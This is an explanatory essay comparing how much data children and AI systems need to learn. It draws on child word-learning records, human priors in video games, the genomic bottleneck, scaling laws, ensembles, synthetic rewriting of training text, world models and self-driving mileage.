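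Model probabilities are a doubtful match for human judgements of grammar. A person can say whether one sentence is grammatical without seeing an alternative, while a BLiMP item only requires the model to rank two sentences. A sentence's probability also depends heavily on its meaning. Using pairs with nearly the same meaning reduces this problem, but it's still unclear how far a correct ranking reflects knowledge of grammar. The human benchmark comes from 20 adults who each judged 335 pairs, not from children.

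The training also differs from a child's experience. A model limited to 100 million words may process each one ten times, whereas a child hears a sentence once. The highest-scoring models also fill in blanks using later words, which a listener would not yet have heard. GPT-2, which predicts each word only from the words before it, reached just 75% on BLiMP with 100 million words. Some of these differences favour the models, so the scores may understate the human advantage.

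### Children learn more from each word as they grow

All these comparisons treat sample efficiency as a fixed property of the learner. In a 2026 study, Frank examined whether it changes as learning goes on. He used records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months from five datasets (three American English, one Norwegian and one Japanese). Parents had used a standard checklist to mark the words their child said, and every child had at least three checklists from different ages.

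Frank's model treats each word as a bucket and each time the child hears it as a drop. When the bucket is full, the child starts to say the word. Some words have bigger buckets than others, and some children collect water more efficiently. The model also lets the drops grow as the child gets older:

log-odds of saying a word = child's starting level + κ × log(age ÷ 18 months) − difficulty of the word

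The exponent κ (kappa) measures acceleration. Children hear words at a roughly constant rate over these ages, so a child twice as old has heard about twice as many. If κ is 1, each word heard counts equally, and the odds of saying a word rise in proportion to the total heard. If κ is above 1, words heard later count for more.

The five datasets gave average values of the exponent κ between 10.6 and 13.3. A child with a 10% chance of saying a word at 18 months would have a 13% chance by 24 months if κ were 1, and a 75% chance if κ were 11.5, the value for one of the American datasets.

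To illustrate the change, Frank says that a toddler may need to hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it a day later. The checklist data stop at age three, so they don't cover the "ibex" case, but they show the same trend. Frank combined the ages at which children learned words with how often those words occur in speech to children, and estimated that later-learned words needed far fewer exposures. Part of the decline occurs because later words are also rarer. However, a version of the model with κ fixed at 1 produced a much smaller decline and spread the learning of the checklist words out to age 21.

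For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 24 million words of conversation with children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. He tracked how the probability a model gave each word improved during training, and expressed the steepness of the improvement on the same scale as κ. The values clustered around 1, meaning that learning did not accelerate. Because each model had gone through its text repeatedly, he also trained 180 separate models on 18 amounts of text, from half a million words to the full 24 million. These showed no acceleration either.

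The models' overall error followed a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts error from the amount of training data. Each doubling of the text, whether from 1 million to 2 million words or from 10 million to 20 million, removed about a fifth of the error that more data could still remove. For children, the equivalent benefit of each doubling grew with experience. If this is right, no single ratio can describe the gap between children and models, because children become more sample-efficient while the models do not.

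An exponent of 11 describes how steeply the chance of saying a word rises with age, so it does not mean that children learn eleven times as fast. A sharp threshold can also produce a steep rise. If a child began to say "book" at exactly the thousandth hearing, the fitted exponent would be very large even though every hearing had counted equally. When Frank allowed some words to have steeper curves than others, the model fitted better and the exponents were between 11.6 and 15.3, but he warns that the two sets of values are not directly comparable.

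The comparison with GPT-2 has a related weakness, because a child either says a word or doesn't, while a model's probability for the word can improve gradually. Frank refitted the children's data with the type of curve he had used for the models, and the exponents remained far above 1. The calculation is then the same for both, but the data are still words spoken by children and probabilities assigned by models.

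Researchers have extensively checked the checklists that parents fill in, but a child who understands "spoon" and cannot yet pronounce it counts as not knowing the word. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from children getting better at speaking. The evidence is also a statistical fit, not an experiment that changed what children heard. Frank suggests that the acceleration could occur because older children remember more, process speech faster and use the words they already know to work out new ones, but his data cannot separate these explanations.

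GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the versions in this study were tiny by current standards. Leading models' in-context learning looks more like the learning of the child at the zoo. Models usually develop this ability only after training on far more language than a child hears, although Frank notes that training designed to teach rapid word learning might produce it sooner.

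## What a child brings to learning: inherited structure, the senses and earlier experience

A preschooler who picks up the word "ibex" at the zoo already knows what animals are and that people name the things they point at, so she starts with a strong prior. Word counts leave that prior out, and it may explain part of the gap between children and language models. She inherited some of it and acquired some through her eyes, ears and hands.

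### Why a good prior saves observations

Imagine two people sitting down to an unfamiliar video game with a million possible sets of rules. The first player considers all million equally likely. Everything she tries gives her a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the blue block kills her. As in Twenty Questions, about 20 well-chosen tests are enough to single out one rule set in a million. The second player knows similar games and starts with ten candidates. He needs four tests, since three can separate only eight possibilities. In general:

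number of tests = log₂(number of equally likely hypotheses), rounded up

This is the simplest case of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of what happened if that hypothesis were true. Here the second probability is always 1 or 0, so each hypothesis is either kept or ruled out. Both players learn in the same way, and the second is faster only because of where he started.

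He began with 100,000 times fewer hypotheses but needed only five times fewer tests. Priors save many more tests when the alternative is to assume nothing. Suppose the screen shows 100 blocks in four colours, and each block is either safe or deadly. If every combination is equally likely, the player learns nothing about the other blocks by touching one, so she has to touch all 100. If she assumes that blocks of the same colour behave alike, only 16 combinations remain, and four touches are enough.

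The assumption can also be wrong. A player who gives the other possibilities some probability will eventually notice, but one who gives them zero probability never will, because evidence changes a probability by multiplying it, which leaves zero at zero.

### Taking away what players know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people depend on such assumptions. They built a game in which the player fetches a key and takes it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink monster. Then they redrew the game to hide familiar cues. The goal and the shortest route stayed the same, and nobody told the players what the goal was. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version.

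| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Background textures, and platforms and ladders no longer match each other | 7.6 | 14.8 |
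| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues removed together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went for the key first. When the key looked like a plain block, only 42 of the 120 players reached it before the door. But general assumptions mattered more than specific ones like "keys open doors". Players did worst when they couldn't tell which things were worth investigating, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike.

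The average of 20 minutes may understate how hard the last version was. Many people gave up, the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, the researchers trained a reinforcement learning program on redrawn versions of a smaller game. Hiding the meaning of objects, their locations or the usable surfaces did not slow the program significantly, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Even before training, its type of neural network has a prior, because it is designed to treat similar patches of an image similarly, and this probably explains the slowdown.

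When the researchers redrew the same smaller game to hide the cues, the number of actions people needed to finish it rose from about 3,000 to 6,500. The program took about 4 million either way, so people were still some 600 times as efficient. That doesn't prove that people have a better learning method, because they still knew, for example, that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. In the hardest version of the larger game, the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They could barely finish that version themselves, even though they had played an earlier one hundreds of times.

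Strong assumptions sometimes make players do worse. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards along the way and collected almost four times as much reward as the people did.

### Giving the assumptions to a program

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) took the opposite approach and built human-like assumptions into a game-playing program called EMPA. It assumes that a game consists of objects, that objects of the same kind behave alike, and that things happen when objects touch. Some objects may chase or avoid others, and a game ends when the last object of some kind disappears. With ten kinds of object, these assumptions still allow 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games,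 but by the formula above, the answers to about 125 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify one.

EMPA uses Bayes' rule to score possible game rules against its observations so far. It then looks for pairs of objects that it has not yet observed touching and plans a route to bring them together. To win, it simulates the results of possible moves under the most probable rules.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, in which every object was a plain coloured block. They measured efficiency by how many levels a player completed and how few actions that took. EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games, and it was more often ahead than behind. DDQN, a neural network that learns from scratch by reinforcement, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game where players push boxes into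 holes to reach a key, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to solve the first two and never solved the rest.

EMPA's advantage came only partly from knowing what kinds of rules to expect. It also planned its exploration, and when the researchers replaced this with random moves, it failed badly at games where a player must do several things in order before anything useful happens.

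In the comments on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, one reader objected that EMPA isn't a deep learning system, so it provides no evidence about why neural networks need so much data. Another replied that EMPA shows where human efficiency may come from. A known inference method learns as fast as people do once it has informative priors, so people don't necessarily have a better algorithm. The reply is reasonable, but EMPA's priors fit its tasks unusually well. Its hypotheses are written in the same description language as the games, and it is given a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to find them in an image. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work as well where its assumptions fit less closely.

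More recent evidence comes from deep networks that acquired their assumptions by training. Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, gave eight language models text descriptions of twelve games of the same kind, with colour names for the objects. The models learned in context, and on levels they won, most needed roughly as many actions as people to win for the first time. Networks that learned from scratch needed orders of magnitude more. However, the language models solved only 11% to 65% of levels, while people solved 75%. The models also tended to repeat their first winning route even when they had noticed a shorter one.

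The instructions helped the models by describing how grid games generally work and giving hints about discovering rules, and nobody outside the companies knows what was in the models' training data. Still, the result weakens the first reader's objection, because a deep network that has already learned many other things can learn an unfamiliar game about as fast as a person.

### Evolution as pretraining

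Children must get their assumptions from somewhere other than the trillions of words that language models learn from. Many people answer that evolution did for us what pretraining does for a model. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) defends a version of this view with examples of innate animal behavior. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a newly hatched spider is ready to hunt. Different species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrow, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the kind its biological parents dug.

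Zador describes evolution as an outer loop, which gathers information through natural selection over many generations, and learning as an inner loop, which runs within one life. A neural network that starts from random weights has to get from training what a child gets from both. On this view, it is unfair to compare the network's training data with one childhood.

Patel replies in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. It has about 3 billion letters, and since DNA has four different letters, each carries 2 bits:

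3 billion letters × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes

(Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes gives each letter of the genome a whole byte.) Trinity Large's 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 800 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much as the genome can hold. Specifying every connection in the brain would take far more. Zador estimates that picking one target among 100 billion nerve cells takes 37 bits. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Even at one bit per synapse, the low estimate that *Lost in translation* quotes, the genome would be about 16,000 times too small.

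Patel is right that evolution cannot have passed down the strengths of individual connections, but it could have passed down rules for making them. An instruction short enough for a gene to encode, such as "connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours", is enough to wire a grid of any size. Zador thinks that the genome holds many such rules, and that having to fit everything into the genome, the "genomic bottleneck", may favour rules that are useful in many situations.

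Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea on artificial networks and found that a short description can give a network a great deal of skill before it is trained. Their "genome" was a small network of about 2,000 parameters, which generated the weights of a larger network of about 600,000 parameters for recognising handwritten digits. Before any training of its own, the large network recognised 94% of digits correctly, compared with 10% with random weights and about 98% after full training.

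On a harder task with colour photographs, networks with an artificial genome started at a higher level but then improved along the same path as the others, so the genome did not make them better at learning. The head start also helped with only some new tasks. A genome developed for digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing types. Keeping only the first layers of the photograph network, which respond to simple visual features, did help with house numbers. A compression of about 300 times is far below 600,000, although brains may repeat the same wiring so often that they compress much better.

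Even a genome of limited size can carry a strong prior, because each bit can halve the number of hypotheses. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that everything an adult has learned about English amounts to 12.5 million bits, and one percent of the genome could hold nearly five times that. No genome contains English vocabulary, and the body needs most of the useful DNA for other things. But a few million bits about what objects, people and languages are generally like would fit.

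The genome could also specify the brain's goals. Patel suggests that evolution may have found the brain's loss functions, the measures of error or success that guide its learning. In *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, former DeepMind neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone attributes the brain's advantage mainly to its reward functions and less to its architecture. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a similar proposal by Byrnes, in which a learning subsystem starts out more or less random, like an untrained network, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies its goals and rewards.

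The genome might have to specify very little for an infant to learn faces. According to Zador, monkeys prefer faces the first time they see them. An infant with such a preference will spend a lot of time looking at faces and can then learn the particular ones around her, so the genome doesn't need to store what anyone looks like.

Curiosity is the best-supported example in machines. Some Atari games give almost no points until the player has completed a long series of steps, and programs rewarded only for points rarely get that far. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says that Agent57, a program with an added reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, passed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual set. This shows that a simple reward can make a hard game learnable. Nobody has measured how much of children's sample efficiency comes from their rewards. According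 to the same post, Byrnes doubts that it is a large share.

### How much data comes through the senses

Besides what she inherited, a child has years of seeing, hearing and touching. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that this makes her data far larger than a language model's. He estimated how much reaches a child's brain through the two optic nerves in the 16,000 hours she is awake before her fourth birthday, which is 57.6 million seconds:

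2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second × 57.6 million seconds ≈ 1,150 terabytes

He compared this with a model's training text of 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each, or 20 terabytes. By this estimate, the four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data as the model.

The LessWrong post reworks the calculation. Recordings from the retinas of guinea pigs suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits per second on average, not 10 bytes. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the post counts the second eye as adding only a fifth to the million fibres of the first. It extends the period to age 12, or about 200 million waking seconds:

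1.2 million fibres × 10 bits per second × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits = 300 terabytes

Training sets have since grown, and the largest for open models contain around 40 trillion tokens, or 80 terabytes at two bytes per token. This reduces the child's lead to about four times. If each token counts as only 4 bits because text is so predictable, the lead rises to about 15 times.

The optic nerve's signal is also largely predictable. A child who stares at her bedroom wall for a minute receives hundreds of millions of bits and learns almost nothing. Patel estimates that everything a person senses from birth to adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far below Trinity Large's 17 trillion. By that estimate the child receives much less data than the largest models, although the other estimate puts her ahead. Whether she receives more or less depends on how much of what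 she sees counts as new, which neither calculation determines.

People who are blind from birth, and even people who are both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as everyone else, except where a task needs the missing sense. Byrnes thinks that more than 99% of sensory data is visual, although he says he hasn't checked the figure. If he is right, a blind 12-year-old has received only about 3 terabytes through her other senses, less than the text used to train a leading model. The post's own guess is that the other senses might roughly double the total from vision, which would leave her with 300 terabytes.

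Patel makes the same argument from blindness and deafness. Neither he nor Byrnes cites a study, but the claim is hard to doubt for blindness, since blind people work as lawyers, programmers and scientists. For people who are both deaf and blind, much probably depends on how early someone starts teaching them through touch. Patel adds that deaf people manage with far less language than the 200 million tokens he estimates for a hearing person. That is doubtful for deaf children whose parents sign, because signing is language too.

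Blind people's abilities show that the sheer volume of visual data isn't what makes humans efficient learners, but experience of the world may still matter. A blind child still picks up cups, bumps into tables and hears how people react to what she does. A learner may gain more from a few terabytes of such experience than from many terabytes of text or video. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, argues that intelligence involves much more than language, and cites young children as evidence. The LessWrong post suggests that a child forms most of her concepts without words and then only has to attach labels to them. When someone points at a zebra and names it, she already has the concept of a striped animal shaped like a horse.

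Another commenter on the post points out that people can seek out information they lack and have their mistakes corrected. Pretraining text doesn't adapt to a model's mistakes. This seems a more promising explanation than the number of bits, but it hasn't been measured either.

### What a prior leaves unexplained

In simple video games, priors probably explain most of the gap. EMPA reached human efficiency with built-in assumptions, and language models came close with assumptions they had acquired. There is no comparable experiment for language, since nobody can raise a child without inherited structure. Researchers can, however, give a language model a head start. In one study that the LessWrong post describes, a model first learned to predict non-linguistic patterns that simple rules produce on a grid. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. That improvement is useful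 but very small compared with a gap of thousands of times, though evolution may well have produced much better priors.

Patel raises a harder problem for this explanation. Once people are educated, he says, they don't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. AI companies, by contrast, pay at least hundreds of experts for each new skill, even though their models have already been trained on far more text than any person has read. The experts write example answers, explain their reasoning and draw up scoring guides. Some only turn old documents into polished Word files. A model trained on countless documents and software manuals can hardly lack background knowledge about Word.

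The argument works less well for physical skills. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while robots trained on millions of hours of demonstrations cannot handle complex, open-ended tasks. Text contains little information about balance or grip, so a missing prior could still explain this gap.

The number of examples companies buy is also only a rough guide to how many their models need. A company with millions of users wants its model to handle rare cases reliably, and may pay for far more examples than the model would need to reach the level of a competent beginner. Pretrained models can also learn quickly in context, as they did in the games. Changing the weights seems to be the slow part. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed hundreds of exposures to store a fact in their weights, although they started from scratch, without the broad knowledge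 of a leading model. A person who hears a friend's new address once or twice can often still remember it the following week. A richer prior would help a pretrained model make sense of the address, but would not by itself store it in the weights.

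## Using more computation to learn from less data

A student with only one past exam paper can learn more from it by working through it several times, trying a second method on each question and making up variations. A machine can similarly use more computation to learn more from the same data, and developers have a growing reason to try this. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the stock of web text grows by 3%, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold.

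### What a bigger model can save

One way to spend more computation is to train a larger model. Larger models learn more from the same text, and a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, usually called the Chinchilla law, gives an estimate of how much more:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited text. The researchers fitted the constants A, B, a and b to the results of over 400 training runs. The exponents a and b set how quickly the second and third terms shrink as the model and the text grow.

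The original paper gave a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart and found that these values fitted them badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents are 0.3478 and 0.3658. For the model named Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion training tokens, the corrected law gives:

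L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

The last two terms are nearly equal because the model's builders were trying to get the lowest loss for their budget. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger has to make do with 1% less text. The larger size removes about a percent of the size term, and the missing text adds about b percent to the data term. At the best balance, the two changes cancel out:

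a × size term = b × data term

The size term is then b/a times the data term, and together they come to 1 + b/a times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term can be 1 + b/a times as big before its loss is as high as the original model's. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^b, the infinitely large model can reach the same loss with less text by a factor of:

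(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

This comes to about 8.5 with the original exponents and about 7 with the corrected ones. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the same law to much smaller models and got different exponents, 0.283 and 0.435, but these also give 8.5. Under the corrected law, an infinitely large model could match Chinchilla with roughly 200 billion tokens. That is still about 375 times the 400 million words a well-read 20-year-old has taken in.

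This result bears on the popular explanation that people need little data because their brains are so big. *The data black hole at the center of AI* sets out the argument. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times the size of a leading model with some 5 trillion, and a few more years of growth might give models human sample efficiency. Patel responds that, under the scaling law, even an infinitely large model would cut the data needed by a factor of only about ten, while people are thousands to millions of times as efficient as models. Starting from the best balance of model size and data, a 20-fold increase in size would cut the data needed by a factor of about four.

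The answer is less decisive for models whose size and training data were never balanced. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run often train a small one on far more text, up to 2,000 tokens per parameter instead of Chinchilla's 20. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, the size term is more than five times the data term, and an infinitely large model could match it with about 170 times less text. So some of the most extreme ratios between the amounts of text that machines and people learn from partly reflect a decision to build small models. Even so, the infinitely large model would still need about 90 billion tokens.

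The law is also least reliable when model size and data are badly out of proportion, which is where this argument relies on it most. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that its errors then reach several percent of the loss. That is serious, because for Chinchilla the size and data terms together make up only 8% of the loss. Their correction raises the sum of the two terms to a further power. The derivation above still holds, because two equal sums remain equal when raised to the same power, but the fitted exponents change and so does the answer. The saving of 7 or 8.5 times is therefore rough, though the true figure would have to be far higher for size alone to close the gap. The estimate also describes one family of networks with one way of learning. A brain that learns differently might make much better use of its size, and Patel concludes that people are on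 a different scaling curve.

### Training longer on the same text

The D in the formula counts tokens that the model sees once. Developers can also repeat the text, but *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that the gains shrink quickly after about four passes.

Kim and colleagues looked for better ways to use the extra computation. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens of web text, which is also Patel's estimate of how much language a person hears and reads by adulthood. With the usual settings, more computation eventually made the results worse. A model with 300 million parameters got worse after too many passes through the text, and one with 1.4 billion did worse than one with 600 million. The models were overfitting, meaning they learned accidental details of the training text that didn't help with other text.

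Methods for preventing this are called regularisation. The researchers used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if training on the data keeps increasing it. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount of weight decay. With this change, larger models were consistently better.

The researchers then trained an ensemble, a group of models that learn from the same text but start from different random points, and averaged the models' predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. This may be because each model learns only some of the useful patterns in the text, and different models learn different ones.

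Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, found a way to build an ensemble with less computation. They trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens and repeatedly raised and lowered the size of its learning steps. Large steps pushed the model away from its current solution, and small steps let it settle into a new one. They saved a copy each time it settled. After a warm-up period, each copy also learned to imitate the predictions of the one before. Two runs, with 256 passes over the text in all, produced 128 copies, and the researchers used separate text to choose each copy's weight when averaging their predictions.

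The table gives the savings from both studies. A saving of 2 means the comparison method would need twice as much text to reach the same loss.

| Method | Training tokens | Saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model of 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 200 million | 2.09 | Tuned repetition with ordinary weight decay |
| One infinitely large model (extrapolated) | 200 million | 2.29 | Same |
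| Ensemble of five models of 1.4 billion parameters | 200 million | 3.75 | Same |
| Unlimited ensemble of infinitely large models (extrapolated) | 200 million | 5.17 | Same |
| Ensemble of saved copies, 256 passes | 100 million | 12 | nanochat, a basic training recipe |
| Ensemble of saved copies, 960 passes | 100 million | 12.9 | Same |

The figures of 5.17 and 12.9 are not directly comparable. An ordinary, well-regularised ensemble already needed about 10 times less data than the nanochat recipe, so most of the 12.9 came from earlier methods. Multiplying these savings by the 7 or 8.5 from the scaling law would double-count, because large models already account for part of them. The estimate for one infinitely large model is a second piece of evidence against the synapse argument. With about as much language as a person receives, unlimited size and the right regularisation would reduce the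 data needed by a factor of only a little over two.

Returns were already diminishing. When Mandal and colleagues nearly quadrupled the number of passes, the saving rose only from 12 to 12.9. The resulting model was still weak by current standards. It correctly answered 49% of the questions in a standard test of easy school science, where most questions offer four choices.

The data savings were larger when Kim and colleagues continued training a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings averaged 39.2%. The researchers estimated that the ensemble reduced the data needed by a factor of 17.5. Part of the saving came from better settings and repeating the data, which raised a single model's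 score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%. The result suggests that inefficient training accounts for some of the large data requirement that Patel describes in pretrained models.

An ensemble takes more computation to use than a single model, because every member has to process every question. Distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the output of others, can remove most of that extra computation. A single distilled model of 300 million parameters kept 83% of the benefit of an ensemble of eight models of that size.

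It is unclear whether the savings would hold for leading models. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict about the same saving at any scale. Qin and colleagues found that repeating text helps less when models are larger or have more text per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, their formula implies that endless repetition is worth at most two extra copies of the text for a 3-billion-parameter model and about half a copy for a 70-billion-parameter model. Their largest model had only 600 million parameters, so the second figure is a long extrapolation. They also did not test ensembles, which may keep helping after repetition stops helping.

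### Rewriting the text

A student who rewrites her notes as questions and answers adds no facts to them, but she may remember them better. Developers now rewrite training text in a similar way.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a language model rephrase each of 164,000 web documents 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia. Adding these versions to the original 200 million tokens reduced the data needed by a factor of 1.48 compared with the best training on the originals alone. The factor rose to 1.80 when the language model instead wrote explanations of how each part of a document led to the next, and the researchers inserted these into the document. However, the language model, Llama 3.1 8B, had been trained on far more text, and some of its knowledge may have passed into what it wrote. The researchers argue that this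 doesn't account for the whole benefit.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, generated new training text without an outside writer. Their method first finds pairs of related documents in the training text, such as a research paper and a program that implements its idea. It then trains a model to write the second document when given the first. Finally, the model uses documents from the whole collection to write new ones, which often present the same idea from another angle. They tested the method on 3-billion-parameter models trained on up to a trillion tokens.

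Training on the new documents worked better than training on the originals 20 times. It produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from training on 20 times as much real text. This doesn't mean the new documents could replace 60% of that text, because the first additional documents usually help most.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues reported a stricter test in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (October 2026). A model trained on 5 billion tokens rewrote its own training text as tutorials, tables, mathematical expositions and lists of questions and answers. A new model of the same size, trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites, beat the best model trained on the originals alone. This held at every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters. When trained only on the originals, the largest model got worse after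 three passes.

A model can learn from text rewritten by a model no bigger than itself. The rewrites can't contain new evidence about the world, but they can present the existing evidence in forms that are easier to learn from. A model must see a fact many times to store it in its weights, and rewriting lets it see the fact in different forms.

Researchers also disagree about whether paraphrases help larger models. Qin and colleagues predict from their small models that paraphrases stop helping at about 7 billion parameters. But Roberts and colleagues trained a model of 22 billion parameters with 32% rewritten text, and it had a lower loss than one trained only on natural text. It also predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the model that wrote the rewrites, with a tenth of the training computation. The model that wrote the rewrites was an external one, trained on better mathematics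 and code than the natural text contained, so this experiment does not show how much a large model could gain from rewriting its own data.

### Practice inside a world model

Text is a fixed record, but someone learning to play a game or drive a car also has to find out what her own actions do. A program can save real attempts by learning a world model, an internal simulator that predicts what follows from an action. The usual procedure goes like this:

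1. The program plays the real game for a while and records what it saw, what it did, what happened next and what reward it received.
2. It trains the world model on these recordings, so that the model can predict the next situation and the reward from the current situation and a chosen action.
3. It starts from a recorded situation and plays on inside the world model. A ball is coming towards the paddle, say, and the program tries moving left, moving right and staying still.
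4. It adjusts its strategy towards the actions that led to high predicted rewards.
5. It returns to the real game with the improved strategy. The new recordings show where the world model was wrong, and the cycle begins again.

One minute of real play can provide the starting points for hours of imagined play. The last step matters because the program may learn to exploit mistakes in its own simulator, such as a wall that the simulator lets it walk through.

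EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, uses its world model in two further ways. Before each move, it samples a few possible actions and simulates their consequences, spending most of its simulations on the promising ones. It also goes back over old recordings with its improved model to learn more from them. A standard test allows 100,000 steps of real play, about two hours, on each of 26 Atari games. EfficientZero V2 scored above the human benchmark on 15 of them, and its median score was 1.29 times the benchmark.

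The program did much better than the human benchmark in some games and much worse in others, which the average doesn't show. In Asterix, a fast arcade game, it scored 62,000 points against 8,500 for the human benchmark. In Private Eye, where the player has to search a large area and rewards are rare, it scored 100 against about 70,000. In Seaquest, it scored 2,000 against 42,000. A program cannot use a simulator to learn about a reward the program has never found, while people have assumptions that help them decide where to look.

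Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to play Minecraft without touching the real game. Its developers trained a world model on 2,500 hours of recorded play by hired players, with labels for important events that could serve as rewards, and the program then practised inside this simulator. It was the first to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, a task that takes thousands of actions in the right order, and it used a hundredth of the data of an earlier approach. With keyboard and mouse data for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, the world model learned most of what it could learn about the effects of actions from the full set.

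That is a large saving, but it doesn't match human efficiency. Someone who played Minecraft for two hours every day would take more than three years to reach 2,500 hours, and the recordings show people who already knew how to play.

Byrnes objects to counting only real experience. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that played 40 million games against itself. Suppose someone showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the other 39,999,900 "in its head". Byrnes says he would find that interesting but would still care about the 40 million. A person who replays a chess game in her mind is not paying attention to anything else, so imagined practice uses up her limited hours just as real practice does. Byrnes said, when asked, that he did not find it plausible that the brain runs such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real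 time.

He is right if the purpose is to compare how people and machines learn. By that standard, a program that needs a million imagined attempts is a slow learner. An engineer cares about which attempts are expensive. A simulated crash uses little electricity, so a world model can remove a practical shortage of data even if the program trained inside it learns slowly.

This also helps explain why companies have mostly trained language models without a separate world model to practise in. In programming and mathematics, running the code or checking the answer often takes less computation than predicting the result with a large network. A learned simulator would be more useful for tasks where real attempts are slow or expensive.

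### Learning to drive

Driving is one such task. A teenager needs perhaps 20 to 30 hours of practice. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla, or about 330,000 and 17 million times as long as 20 hours of practice.

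The ratios shrink if the teenager's earlier experience counts as training too. By 16, she has been awake for about 80,000 hours. On that basis, Tesla's total is about 4,000 times hers and Waymo's about 80 times. Patel also counts this earlier experience and estimates the remaining gap at three to four orders of magnitude for both companies. Miles driven are only a loose measure of training data. Most are uneventful, the companies need not train on all of them, and they also need many miles just to measure how often their cars have rare accidents.

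A lack of imagined practice can't be the main explanation, because self-driving systems already train in simulation. Waymo trains its driving software on billions of simulated miles, and its recent world model generates matching views for the car's cameras and laser sensors. Tesla trains its software in a simulator that was itself trained on video from customers' cars.

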